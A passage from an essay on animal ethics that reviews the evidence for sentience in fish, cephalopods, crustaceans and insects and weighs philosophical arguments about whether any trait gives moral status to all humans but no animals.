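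8. It values a painkiller when injured. It might dose itself, return to a place where it found relief, or choose the drug over food. Birch and colleagues find this marker compelling even on its own.

They then count the criteria that an animal meets with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight amount to "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six to "strong", three or four to "substantial" and two to "some". With one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely", meaning unlikely if researchers have looked hard and found nothing, and unknown if they have barely looked. Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish do not convincingly meet any. The 2021 results for invertebrates were as follows.

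| Group | Criteria met | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | strong |
| Cuttlefish and squid | 4 each | substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | substantial |
| Spiny lobsters and caridean shrimps | 2 each | some |
| Nautiluses and penaeid shrimps | 1 each | unknown |

A low count of criteria met reflects missing research. Birch and colleagues found no good evidence that any group failed a criterion, though they were examining animals already thought to be plausible candidates. Penaeid shrimps, the kind farmed commercially, have one of the lowest counts because hardly anyone has studied them. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and co-authors applied the same criteria to insects and found that adult flies and cockroaches met six.

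How much a marker should change someone's mind depends on how much more common it is among animals that feel than among animals that don't. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that crabs are sentient and thinks wound-tending is three times as likely in a sentient animal as in one that feels nothing. Seeing crabs tend their wounds would raise the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or a probability of 43%. A second, independent marker of the same strength would raise it to 69%. The second marker would add much less if it were largely the first in another form. For example, criteria 4 and 8 both concern responses to painkillers, so meeting both does not count as two fully separate pieces of evidence. The probability falls if a careful search fails to find a marker, but it stays the same if nobody has tested for it.

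Birch and colleagues avoid such numbers because they think any weights would be partly arbitrary. Their simple count has a similar weakness, since it gives equal weight to having nociceptors and choosing a painkiller. They present it only as a rule of thumb.

### Trout and octopuses

Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle published the best-known experiment on fish pain in 2003. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* (Elwood, 2021) describes how they injected the lips of rainbow trout with acetic acid, bee venom or harmless salt water, and handled a fourth group without injecting it. All the fish breathed faster and stopped eating, but the effects lasted longer in those given acid or venom. These fish also rocked from side to side on the gravel, and those given acid rubbed their lips against the gravel and the tank walls.

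Sneddon then gave some trout morphine along with the acid, and they rocked and rubbed much less. A third experiment is evidence that the morphine wasn't just making them drowsy. Trout normally keep away from unfamiliar objects. Those injected with acid stopped doing so, as if the pain distracted them, but those also given morphine avoided the object as usual. If morphine had only made the fish drowsy, it should have made them even less attentive.

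Cod injected with acid reacted differently and did not rub the injured place, according to Elwood. Scientists have found at least nociception in several more species, including salmon, goldfish and zebrafish. *Advancing Zebrafish (Danio rerio) Welfare Using Immersion Analgesics*, a 2025 paper, treats fish pain as confirmed, but the marker method cannot establish that because each result still needs interpretation.

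In 2021 the neurobiologist Robyn Crook tested octopuses with a method developed for rats. She let small octopuses explore a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped one at the other, and noted which each preferred. The next day she injected some with acid in one arm and confined them in their preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When she let them choose again several hours later, they avoided that chamber, while octopuses injected with salt water had not changed their preference. This was not a reflex response, since the octopuses were avoiding a place they remembered.

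In a second experiment, Crook followed the acid with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and put the octopuses in the chamber they had liked less, which they then came to prefer. Octopuses given salt water instead of acid before the lidocaine did not, so the drug apparently appealed only to injured animals. The acid-injected octopuses also groomed the injection site with their beaks until they had removed a small patch of skin, and lidocaine stopped the grooming.

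This experiment was the main evidence that octopuses meet criterion 8, but it lacked a control group. Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, an update of their 2021 review, that no octopus received acid followed by salt water in the second chamber. Without that group, nobody can tell whether the octopuses liked the place where the pain stopped or just disliked the place where it began. The team therefore lowered its confidence in criterion 8 from high to medium. In the update's discussion, octopuses now meet six criteria, although the abstract still gives seven. On the original scale, going from seven to six lowers the rating from "very strong" to "strong".

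### Hermit crabs and bumblebees

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to those of others. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. At the same voltage, crabs in less preferred shells were more likely to leave, and in a related experiment they left at lower voltages. A reflex should not depend on the quality of the shell. Crabs were also less likely to come out when the water smelled of a predator. When crabs that had stayed in their shells after a shock were offered a new shell, sometimes a day later, they approached it sooner and inspected it more briefly before moving in than crabs that had not been shocked.

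Even so, Birch and colleagues have only medium confidence that hermit crabs and their relatives make the trade-offs that criterion 5 requires. Newer research has strengthened the case for other crabs. In 2024 Stuart Barr and Elwood found that shore crabs weigh shocks against bright light, from which they normally shelter. Whether the crabs returned to a shelter where they had been shocked depended on the strength of the shock and the brightness outside. In the same year Eleftherios Kasiouras, Sneddon and colleagues recorded signals reaching the central nervous system of shore crabs when they applied acid or pressure to the crabs' soft tissues. This finding bears on criterion 3, where confidence had been low for all crabs and lobsters.

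Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, let 41 bees choose between feeders that they could recognise by colour. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% solution, depending on the group. The researchers then heated the first pair to 55 °C, a harmful temperature. When all four feeders held the same solution, the heated pair's share of feeds fell from 50% to 30%. The bees chose the heated feeders more often when the cool ones held weaker solutions.

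The bees' choices also relied on memory. Landings without drinking were less than half as frequent on the last foraging trip as on the first, so the bees had evidently learned what each colour meant instead of testing each feeder. The weighing must therefore have happened in the brain. The statistical evidence for the trade-off is modest, since it came from 32 bees and narrowly passed the usual threshold.

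Two further experiments on bees gave mixed evidence about whether they feel pain. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) describes an experiment in which injured and healthy bees could choose between plain sugar solution and sugar solution with morphine. The injured bees showed no greater relative preference for the morphine than the healthy ones did, which may mean that they felt no pain, or that morphine does not relieve pain in bees. The paper also noted that nobody had yet seen bees groom an injured part for a long time. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024), Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues touched one antenna of each bee with a hot probe, and over the next two minutes the bees groomed that antenna more than the other.

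### The sceptics' case

The Australian neuroscientist Brian Key argued in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016) that structure determines function. In humans, pain depends on the cortex, whose layers and columns of densely connected cells can amplify a signal and combine it with others. Surgery or a stroke that damages certain parts of the cortex can reduce or abolish pain. The fish brain has no comparable circuitry, so Key concludes that a fish cannot feel pain, however it behaves.

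Key and the philosopher Deborah Brown extended the argument to octopuses in *Designing Brains for Pain* (2018). Scientists had removed parts of octopuses' brains and found that different responses to harm depended on different regions. An octopus without one frontal region still swims away from harm and can still learn from electric shocks to avoid something it sees. If pain drives all these responses, several regions must generate it separately, which Key and Brown consider unlikely.

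The weak step in the argument about fish is the move from "humans need a cortex for pain" to "every animal does". Humans also need lungs to get oxygen, but fish use gills. Elwood makes the same point about sight and smell, which very different brains support. If Key requires a close copy of the human cortex, his argument also rules out pain in birds. If he requires only circuits that do the same job, the dispute is about what fish brains can do. A 2026 review, *Fish welfare in a changing world*, concludes that emotional states in fish involve forebrain structures homologous to the mammalian cortex, meaning that both evolved from the same structure. Shared ancestry does not guarantee shared function, but it makes the lack of a cortex a less decisive objection. The argument about octopuses is stronger on learning than on escape, because human reflexes also survive without the brain regions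 that produce pain.

Other critics object to the quality of the experiments. In *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes*, Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2024) argue that welfare rules for fish and aquatic invertebrates need scientifically validated measures, and that the claims behind recent laws deserve organised scepticism. Some later experiments have not matched earlier results. When Newby and Stevens repeated the acid test on trout in 2008, they saw no rocking or rubbing, though Sneddon replied that their methods had differed from hers. Three species of prawn ignored hydrochloric acid, whereas another species had groomed an antenna brushed with acetic acid. Early work suggested that morphine relieved pain in crustaceans, but Stuart Barr and Elwood found that it left shore crabs limp and unresponsive to everything.

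Elwood rejects the charge that the field depends on a few small studies. His own 13 experiments on crustaceans used an average of about 92 animals each. That answers the complaint about sample size, but larger samples cannot show that rubbing or shock avoidance measures pain. The complaint about replication is most serious where a conclusion rests on one experiment, as with criterion 8 in octopuses, which Crook tested using seven or eight animals per group. It is less serious for learning in octopuses, which many laboratories have demonstrated.

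Even perfectly reliable experiments might measure the wrong thing. *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, an opinion article in The Transmitter, cites blindsight as an example. People with this condition report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess what is there, avoid obstacles and learn to react to threats. Flexible behaviour can therefore occur without the experience that normally accompanies it. In another case, bees became more willing to try an ambiguous option after an unexpected taste of sugar, which some researchers interpreted as a sign of positive emotion. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) argues that an increase in appetite would explain the behaviour equally well.

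Researchers can concentrate on abilities that people seem to have only when they are aware. One is trace conditioning, in which a signal ends some time before the harm begins and the learner has to connect the two. In experiments with a tone followed by a puff of air to the eye, people generally learned the connection only if they noticed it. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* (2023) reports trace conditioning in fruit flies. Either flies have some form of awareness or, unlike people, they can learn this way without it, and nobody yet knows how to tell which.

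### What theories of consciousness imply

No accepted theory of consciousness settles which animals can suffer, and the leading theories disagree. On global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as memory, planning and speech. Mammals probably meet this condition, but it is much less certain that insects do. Higher-order theories require a creature to represent its own mental states, which could exclude most animals and perhaps human babies. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that simple experience needs only a unified model of the body moving through its surroundings. The midbrain provides this in vertebrates, and they think part of the insect brain does the same. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka use open-ended learning as a marker of consciousness, and they find it in vertebrates, octopuses and some insects.

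The marker method avoids choosing between these theories by collecting features that are relevant under several of them. The drawback is that anyone convinced of a theory with strict requirements for sentience can accept every experimental result and still deny that a crab feels anything.

The American philosopher Peter Carruthers raises a more radical doubt. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), he accepts global workspace theory for humans and notes that animals' minds resemble ours to different degrees. People grasp what "conscious experience" means from their own case, and Carruthers argues that this concept doesn't determine whether it applies to a mind only partly like ours. He also thinks there is no further property, beyond what the brain does, that an animal either has or lacks. On his view, once we know everything about how a trout's mind works, there is no further fact to discover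 about whether it is conscious, just as no hidden fact decides whether a very large village is a town.

Carruthers's conclusion depends on two disputed premises: that global workspace theory is true and that experience is nothing more than the processes it describes. Many philosophers reject the second, and for them a trout in acid either feels something or doesn't. A blurred boundary would also leave some cases clear, since chimpanzees might fall on one side of it and sponges on the other. If he is right about trout, though, the claim that they feel something is neither true nor false, so it makes no sense to give it a 60% probability. People would have to decide what to care about instead. Carruthers thinks that less depends on the question than others suppose, since scientists can still study what animals want and avoid.

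### What the New York Declaration asserts

*The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), which the philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo organised, states that there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds. It also states that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses and their relatives, crabs and their relatives, and insects. Where such a possibility exists, according to the declaration, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

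The second claim is weaker than some headlines suggested. The signatories do not say that insects are conscious, and they put no number on a "realistic possibility", so someone who thinks it 5% likely that bees feel anything could sign alongside someone who thinks it 80% likely. The Declaration also covers any kind of experience, so an animal that saw colours but never felt pain or pleasure would count as conscious, though ethicists would not usually call it sentient. Under the third claim, people must consider the animals but need not stop fishing, farming or experimenting.

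Critics have objected even to this. According to The Transmitter, 480 researchers eventually signed, but the text's reference to "wide agreement" leaves out prominent sceptics such as Joseph LeDoux, who doubts the evidence for consciousness even in rodents. Crook, Elwood and Lars Chittka, the senior researcher on the bumblebee experiments, were among the first signatories, so the Declaration does not independently confirm their results. Two days after its launch, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami responded with *The Vienna Declaration on The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), which rejects the signatories' concept of consciousness as a confusion inherited from Descartes.

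### Deciding without knowing

This problem is not serious for chickens, pigs and cattle, and they are enough to make claim 1 true. People have to decide how to treat fish, crabs and insects before the science is settled, if it ever is. No experiment can prove that these animals suffer, so requiring proof would mean ignoring them indefinitely. Fully protecting every animal that might suffer would be unworkable, because it would include even nematode worms, which nobody can prove feel nothing.

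Birch sets out a middle course in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence meets two conditions. It must make sentience a realistic possibility that would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the animal's welfare and design precautions. Once an animal qualifies, the public, ideally through panels of ordinary citizens, should look for precautions in proportion to the risk. A precaution should do enough to reduce the risk without costing more than it needs to, and it should be consistent with how society handles similar risks. Birch and colleagues had already made recommendations in this spirit in 2021. They wanted to ban boiling crabs and lobsters alive without stunning them first, wherever a more humane method is available. (British law has since recognised both octopuses and crabs as sentient.)

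The main alternative is to multiply the probability that an animal can suffer by the amount it would suffer if it can. Suppose a government can afford only one of two reforms. The first would spare 1,000 pigs an hour of severe pain each, and the second would do the same for 20,000 crabs. To keep the sum simple, assume that the pain is equally bad for a crab if crabs feel pain at all, which is a large assumption. With a 99% probability that pigs are sentient and 40% for crabs, the expected savings are:

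- pigs: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 hours
- crabs: 20,000 × 0.40 = 8,000 hours

The crabs come first, but if the probability for crabs is only 4%, their total falls to 800 hours and the pigs come first. The ranking changes at just under 5%. The evidence on crabs makes both 4% and 6% look rather low, but it gives no way to choose between them. Birch distrusts such probabilities for this reason. Under his own method, both reforms would be worth considering, and panels would judge whether each is proportionate. This avoids false precision, but it gives less help to a government that can pay for only one reform. Panels of people who enjoy eating crab may also be more likely to judge a precaution proportionate if it is cheap.

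Another well-known objection to multiplication is that a large enough number of animals can outweigh a tiny probability that they suffer. If a third reform would spare a billion farmed insects an hour of pain each, and the probability that insects can suffer is only one in 10,000, the expected saving is still 100,000 hours, more than twelve times the figure for crabs. Sebo has called this kind of result "the rebugnant conclusion". The uncertainty does not average out across the billion insects, because they are probably either all sentient or all not. On these figures, the reform has a 99.99% chance of helping none of them. That will put off people who mainly want to avoid wasting money, but those most concerned to avoid the worst outcome will favour the insects even more strongly.

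The objection is weaker against bees and flies than it first appears. After the experiments on trade-offs, grooming and learning, a one in 10,000 chance that they suffer looks too low, and it is not absurd to care about a billion insects with a 10% chance of suffering. The calculation also assumed that an hour is as bad for an insect as for a pig. If it is 100,000 times less bad, the insects' total at one in 10,000 falls to the equivalent of a single hour for a pig. Comparing the intensity of feelings across species is a separate problem, but a low probability and a low intensity multiply together, so the insects' total is not automatically larger.

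The objection is much stronger against nematodes and microbes, which are so numerous that almost any probability of suffering above zero would let them outweigh everything else. Ignoring probabilities below some cut-off would avoid this, but any particular cut-off looks arbitrary, and an animal just below it would count for nothing however many there were. Birch's second condition offers a better reason for leaving microbes out. Nobody knows what would make a microbe's life go better or worse, so even someone who accepted the sum could not say which policy it favours. Farmed insects are different because farmers choose how to house and kill them, and could choose a faster method of slaughter.

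## Is there a difference that gives moral status to all humans and no animals?

Someone can agree that a pig feels pain and still think that hurting it needs little justification, because it is only a pig. This person rejects claim 2, that seriously harming beings that feel pain needs a strong reason. The position is arbitrary unless some difference between humans and animals explains why humans have moral status and animals have none, or much less. Philosophers have proposed several such differences, but all of them face the problem that humans also differ greatly from one another.

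### Singer's argument from human equality

In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer asked what people can mean when they say that all humans are equal, since humans plainly differ in intelligence, strength, kindness and even sensitivity to pain. He thought equality had a poor foundation if it rested on the claim that these differences are between individuals, and that a person's race or sex is no guide to their abilities. That claim doesn't rule out putting the interests of people with an IQ above 100 before everyone else's, since such a policy ignores race and sex. It also makes the case against racism depend on what future research finds about the causes of differences between groups.

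He concluded that equality is a rule about how to treat people, whatever their abilities turn out to be. His argument has five steps.

1. Equally strong human interests deserve equal weight, whatever the abilities of the people who have them.
2. If a lack of ability is no reason to give a human's interests less weight, it is no reason to give an animal's interests less weight.
3. Species alone is no better a reason than race alone.
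4. No other difference between humans and animals is relevant.
5. So the equally strong interests of animals deserve the same weight.

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan had long found this argument compelling, but in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) he argued that it fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, presents the objection as a dilemma about Singer's principle that like interests deserve equal consideration. If two interests are "like" when they matter equally to the welfare of those who have them, the principle has counterexamples. For instance, many people think an innocent prisoner's misery matters more than a guilty prisoner's, even when the two are equally miserable. If two interests are instead "like" when they are the same in every morally relevant way, the principle avoids such counterexamples but proves nothing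 against speciesism, because a speciesist will say that species is morally relevant.

In his reply, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer defends the principle in its first sense. He points out that punishing the guilty deters crime, so someone who counts everyone's interests equally can still approve of it. Jaquet objects that this explains why we should punish guilty people but not why their suffering would matter less than an innocent person's. He proposes a narrower principle, that nobody's interests count for less because of a merely biological property, such as skin colour, that makes no difference to the mind. Species is such a property and guilt is not, so the prison example doesn't refute the narrower principle. But the principle doesn't rule out giving human interests more weight because humans can reason, since reason is a property of the mind.

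### The species-overlap argument

The species-overlap argument is meant to show that no difference gives moral status to all humans and no animals. Singer argued that any trait basic enough for every human to have will also belong to some animals. Older texts call this the argument from marginal cases, and versions of it go back at least to the philosopher Porphyry in the third century. The argument is clearest when it compares individuals.

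1. If one being has moral status and another lacks it, this is because the first has some morally relevant trait that the second lacks.
2. For some humans, there are animals that have every morally relevant trait those humans have.
3. So if those humans have moral status, those animals have it too.
4. Those humans do have moral status.
5. So those animals have it.

The humans in question are newborn babies, people with very severe cognitive impairments and people with advanced dementia. Newborns can feel pain, but so can pigs, and newborns cannot follow a proof or keep a promise. Some animals also have traits between these extremes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals mentions meerkats that stay with sick relatives at some risk to themselves, and Flint, a healthy young chimpanzee who died three weeks after his mother. The same argument works against someone who grants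 animals a lower status than humans, because they must still find a trait that gives all humans, but no animals, equally high status.

Singer turned the comparison into a test by asking whether experimenters would use an orphaned baby instead of an animal if many people would die without the experiment. He specified an orphan so that parents' feelings would not affect the answer. An adult ape, cat or mouse is more aware of what is happening to it than a newborn and, as far as anyone can tell, at least as sensitive to pain. An experimenter who would use the mouse but not the infant therefore needs a reason other than the infant's mental capacities.

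One common explanation is that every human has intrinsic dignity. Singer objected that this doesn't explain why a newborn has dignity and an elephant doesn't. Some philosophers give more informative replies. They either deny premise 2 by naming a relevant trait that isn't a present ability, such as the potential for reason, or deny premise 1 by claiming that status depends on a being's relations to others.

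### Reason, and Kant's dog

Kant held that rational beings are persons, who exist as ends in themselves, while animals are things, which have value only as means. The best case for drawing the line there starts from people's ability to use reason to evaluate their urges. An angry person can ask whether the urge to hit someone is a good reason to do it, whereas a dog, on this view, just has the urge. Only beings who can ask that question can give each other moral reasons or hold each other to them. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard accepts much of this account of what makes humans different, but thinks people have direct duties to animals.

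Kant argues that a man who shoots his worn-out dog breaks no duty to the dog, because it "cannot judge". His fault is that he hardens himself towards people. One could object that if the dog were a thing, shooting it should harden him no more than scrapping a cart. Kant can fairly answer that a dog's suffering resembles a person's, so a habit of ignoring one could spread to the other. Similarly, someone who enjoyed mutilating lifelike dolls might become callous without wronging any doll.

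Babies are a harder problem for Kant. A newborn cannot judge either, so duties concerning the newborn would also have to be indirect. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that someone who whips a severely brain-damaged child would then be disrespecting only the humanity in himself, when surely he wrongs the child.

Reason may also be the wrong basis for moral status, even for those who have it. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a post from the Uehiro Centre in Oxford, argues that different rights need different qualifications. A right to vote requires some ability to reason, but a right not to be tortured requires only the ability to suffer. Reason can make suffering worse, as when a patient dreads next week's operation, but equal consideration already takes into account the patient's stronger interest in not suffering.

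### A contract among rational agents

Contractualists think of moral rules as those that rational agents would agree on to govern how they live together. Peter Carruthers defended excluding animals on this basis in a 1992 book, *The Animals Issue*. In a later essay, also called *The Animals Issue*, he accepts that most animals have beliefs and desires and can suffer, and he assumes for the sake of argument that their experiences are conscious like ours. He denies only that they are rational agents, by which he means beings that can follow universal rules such as "don't tell lies" and can think about what would happen if everyone followed them.

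Carruthers considers two versions of the contract, from the American philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Rawls imagined people choosing rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their own talents, tastes and place in society from them, so that self-interest leads them to rules that are fair to everyone. For Scanlon, a moral rule is one that nobody seeking free agreement could reasonably reject. Carruthers argues that under both versions rational agents will protect one another, including any rational Martians, and chimpanzees if they turn out to be rational agents, but will have no reason to protect a hen.

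But babies and people with dementia are not among the rational agents who choose the rules either. Carruthers gives two arguments for protecting them. The first is that social stability requires it. Suppose the rules treated such people as property, so that the state could kill a senile man for his organs if it compensated his family. Most people love their children and aged parents as much as anything, so they would resist with violence. Agents who want a peaceful society would foresee this and give every human moral status. The second is that if the rules left non-rational humans unprotected, officials could easily stretch them to threaten rational humans too, because no sharp line separates a rational adult from one whose reason is failing. Excluding animals carries less of this risk because the line between humans and other animals is much easier to see.

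Carruthers considers the objection that some societies have abandoned weak newborns, or left infirm old people to die, and remained stable. He replies that religious belief sustained those customs, and that people on the edge of starvation were withdrawing help, not killing. He also denies that love of pets protects dogs in the way that love of children protects babies. Keeping pets may be a local custom, the attachment is rarely as deep, and it would protect only the species that people keep as pets.

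Both arguments protect a baby for the sake of other people, either the relatives who would riot or the adults whom officials might misclassify. Carruthers says that this doesn't make babies second-class, because they end up with the same basic rights as everyone else. But their rights still depend on facts that could have been otherwise. A rule that allowed experiments only on orphans whom nobody loved might cause no unrest. Parents might fear such a rule because they could die young, and officials might abuse it, but those are strange explanations of why an orphan matters. Alastair Norcross argues that contract theory gives no adequate answer to the overlap argument, and that all well-known versions of the theory beg the question against animals.

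The contract also gives animals very little. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of the 1992 book, Carruthers compares an animal with a beautiful old building. The building has no rights, but its owner may have a duty not to deface it because other people care about it. Animal lovers can similarly object to someone who beats a dog in the street. Their distress is no objection to a factory farm, he argues, because they can avoid the distress by not thinking about what happens there. He admits that this fails to explain why it is wrong to torture a cat at home. His example is Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth for good with her cat, so nobody would ever learn what she did to it. He eventually answers that cruelty shows a bad character, a view close to Kant's.

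Mark Rowlands, in *Animal Rights*, changes the contract to include animals. Rawls's contractors do not know their own talents, because nobody deserves to be born talented. Rowlands argues that nobody deserves to be born rational either, so the contractors should not know whether they will be rational. Someone who might turn out to be a hen would not agree to battery cages. Regan had earlier made a similar suggestion, that the contractors should not know their species.

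The fact that hens can't take part in a discussion doesn't answer the argument, because the veil only sets knowledge aside, and Carruthers accepts that agents could set aside the fact that they are rational. He replies that the result would no longer explain morality. If rational agents construct moral rules in order to live together, we can see where the rules come from and why agents care about them. We can no longer explain either once the contractors have to choose on behalf of beings who could never keep an agreement. Svolba (2016), in *Is there a Rawlsian Argument for Animal Rights?*, also notes that Rowlands's argument depends on a non-standard reading of the veil.

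Rowlands has the stronger argument if the contract is a test of whether rules are fair to everyone they can hurt, and Carruthers does if it is a bargain among those who can keep it. Nothing in the idea of a contract determines which it is. A theorist settles whether animals count when deciding what the contractors are allowed to know, so the contract cannot give an independent reason to include or exclude them.

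### Judging a being by its kind

Carl Cohen, another American philosopher, gave a well-known answer to the overlap argument in a 1986 *New England Journal of Medicine* article defending animal research. He argued that rights arise only among beings who can recognise moral rules that restrict their own interests. Animals cannot do this, and neither can some humans, but Cohen thought those humans keep their rights because they belong to a kind of being that lives by moral rules, whatever their individual abilities. The libertarian philosopher Tibor Machan made a similar point by comparison with a broken chair, which is still a chair even though it is useless for sitting on.

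This view matches how people think about disability. A woman who cannot speak after a stroke has lost something, unlike a dog that cannot speak. Stanley Benn, whose version of the view Singer examined in 1974, added that exploiting a person's lack of reason is unfair, much as stealing from a blind man is especially bad.

Singer replied that neither the dog nor the impaired human is responsible for their mental level, so it is hard to see why exploiting the limitation would be unfair in one case and fair in the other. He then rewrote Benn's passage with races in place of species and IQ in place of rationality. The result defended giving white people with low IQs priority over black people with the same IQs, on the ground that the white average was higher. Singer invented the averages, but the example still shows that a group's average is a bad reason for ranking two individuals who are alike.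 The American philosopher James Rachels applied the same point to an exceptional animal, arguing that if a chimpanzee learned to read and write, it would be absurd to turn it away from a university because most chimpanzees can't.

Cohen could grant the literate chimpanzee full status by saying that a being has it if either the being or its kind is rational. This does not help with a case in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities* (Lloyd, 2021). Gene editing divides humanity into two groups, A and B, that can no longer interbreed, which makes them separate species on one standard definition. A freak mutation then leaves every child in the next generation of A-humans with a severe cognitive impairment that only a few B-humans have. If status depends on what is typical of a species, an impaired A-human has lower status than a B-human with exactly the same mind, which is very hard to believe.

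Kagan also suggested that a being's interests might count for more if typical adults of its species are persons. Singer's *Why Speciesism is Wrong* identifies this as a common position in natural law ethics, which already has a large critical literature. That debate has not settled why species is the right group. A baby is also a primate, a mammal and an animal, and judging it by the typical member of each of those groups would give a different answer. Species helps explain what counts as a misfortune for a being. But misfortune is usually a reason to give someone extra help, and people can help a disabled child without deciding that a pig's pain matters less.

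### Beings that could have been persons

Other replies base moral status on what an individual will be, was or might have been. Babies will be rational one day, and people with dementia once were. But a potential holder of a right does not usually have that right yet. A medical student, for example, is a potential doctor but may not yet prescribe drugs. Singer added that a foetus, or an egg and a sperm considered together, has the same potential as an infant. Basing moral status on potential also excludes anyone with severe and permanent brain damage.

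In 1998 Allen Wood, an American scholar of Kant, proposed a broader account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes. On his view, people owe direct duties to any being that has the potential for reason, once had it, has part of it, or has the conditions that make it possible. The first two categories cover babies and people with dementia. Wood needs the other two to cover humans who were never going to be rational. With all four, his account covers nearly every human, but it also covers many animals, including pigs, because they have memory, desires and feelings, which reason builds on.

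Kagan's proposal, modal personism, is narrower. He calls a being a person if it is self-conscious and at least minimally rational, and a "modal person" if it is not a person but could have been one. On his view, both have higher status than other beings. A woman who suffered brain damage in the womb could have been a person if the pregnancy had gone normally, but a cow could not have been one. Kagan can therefore give the woman higher status than the cow without appealing to species, even if their minds are now alike.

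Kagan thinks most people already believe this. His main example, as described in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (Jaquet, 2025), is Superman dying of exposure to kryptonite. Superman isn't human, but nobody watching thinks his pain matters less for that reason. Jaquet answers that a white woman who despises only black people is still a racist, however well she treats Asians, so people who treat aliens fairly can still be speciesist towards pigs. He also cites an experiment in which most people said they would save a human before an equally intelligent alien.

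It is unclear why a being should have higher status because it could have been a person, as modal personism holds. In *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2016) compares such a being to a kicker in American football who narrowly misses a field goal. The kicker's team has more to regret than if he had missed by a long way, but it gets no points for coming close. DeGrazia also describes two infants who lack the part of the brain needed for consciousness, one because of an accident in the womb and the other because of its genes. If nobody could have existed with different genes, only the first infant could have been a person, so modal personism gives it higher status. Kagan accepts a verdict of this sort, though he understands that others may not. He has since leaned towards thinking that the second infant could have had different genes, which would remove the contrast.

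DeGrazia and Jeff McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, both raise the prospect of genetic enhancement. If a treatment could gradually turn a dog into a person, every untreated dog could have been a person. Kagan can reply that modal personhood comes in degrees and that today's dogs are very far from it. Lloyd tests this reply by imagining a world in which vets give puppies a therapy that makes them somewhat cleverer, but Rover misses out because of a mix-up. On Kagan's view, Rover would have a higher status than an ordinary dog has now, even though he has an ordinary dog's mind, only because of what vets had done to other dogs.

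McMahan also doubts that modal personism protects the people it is meant to protect. He thinks that each of us is essentially a conscious mind, so something that never had the capacity for consciousness could not have become one of us. He argues that in most severely impaired people the damage came before consciousness began, so the resulting individual was never on the way to being a person and modal personism does not protect them. McMahan says this argument depends on a disputed theory of identity, but his other objection does not. Kagan's official definition covers only those who can no longer become persons, which leaves out healthy babies. If Kagan includes beings that can still become persons, a late foetus seems to be closer to personhood than a severely impaired adult, which would make late abortion worse than killing the adult.

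The most promising defence Lloyd finds is that bad luck should not deprive anyone of moral status. But he doubts that narrowly missing a better outcome makes someone unlucky in a way that matters. One child is born poor because her parents lost a fortune on the stock market shortly before her birth, while another is born into a family that has been poor for generations. The first came much closer to being rich, but that gives her no greater claim to help. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* also doubts that Kagan can get beyond an appeal to intuition, whereas *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism* defends a revised version of the view but admits that some problems remain.

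Lloyd thinks that everyone who ranks humans above animals faces the same choice. If they base status on what a being can actually do, some humans have the same status as animals. If they base it on a feature that covers all humans, that feature has so little to do with the individual that its importance is hard to explain. Kagan says he isn't confident that modal personism can be defended. Even if it could, it wouldn't justify how we ordinarily treat animals. According to DeGrazia, Kagan thinks that animals count for a lot and that most of our harmful treatment of them is unjustified.

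### Siding with one's own species

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought the search for a special trait was a mistake. In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, after his death, he argued that the fact that someone is human is already a reason for other humans to help them. He thought that nothing, including humanity, is important to the universe, and that people have no choice but to reason from human concerns.

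Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who come to Earth and study our history. They conclude, impartially and perhaps correctly, that things would go better if they took charge of us, or even removed us. Some humans might side with the aliens because the aliens' reasoning was sound. Williams thought the right question to ask those humans was "Whose side are you on?" If that seems a fair question, loyalty to other humans has some force even if humans aren't cleverer or better than anyone else.

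A white racist could defend loyalty to white people in the same way. Williams thought the cases differ because racists usually feel a need to support their preference with false claims about intelligence or character, while loyalty to humans does not rest on claims that evidence could overturn. But a racist who dropped the false claims and said frankly that he sides with his own would be more honest without his preference being any more acceptable. The absence of false claims therefore cannot be what makes a loyalty permissible.

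A better defence is that some loyalties are plainly acceptable. Parents may put their own children first, and nobody calls this racism. But this loyalty has limits. If a fire traps two children, a father may rescue his own daughter first. He may not take a stranger's kidney to save her, and he certainly may not hurt a stranger to make his daughter's dinner cheaper. Loyalty to humans could therefore justify funding hospitals before animal shelters. It does much less to justify confining a sow for months, because that harms her rather than just failing to help her.

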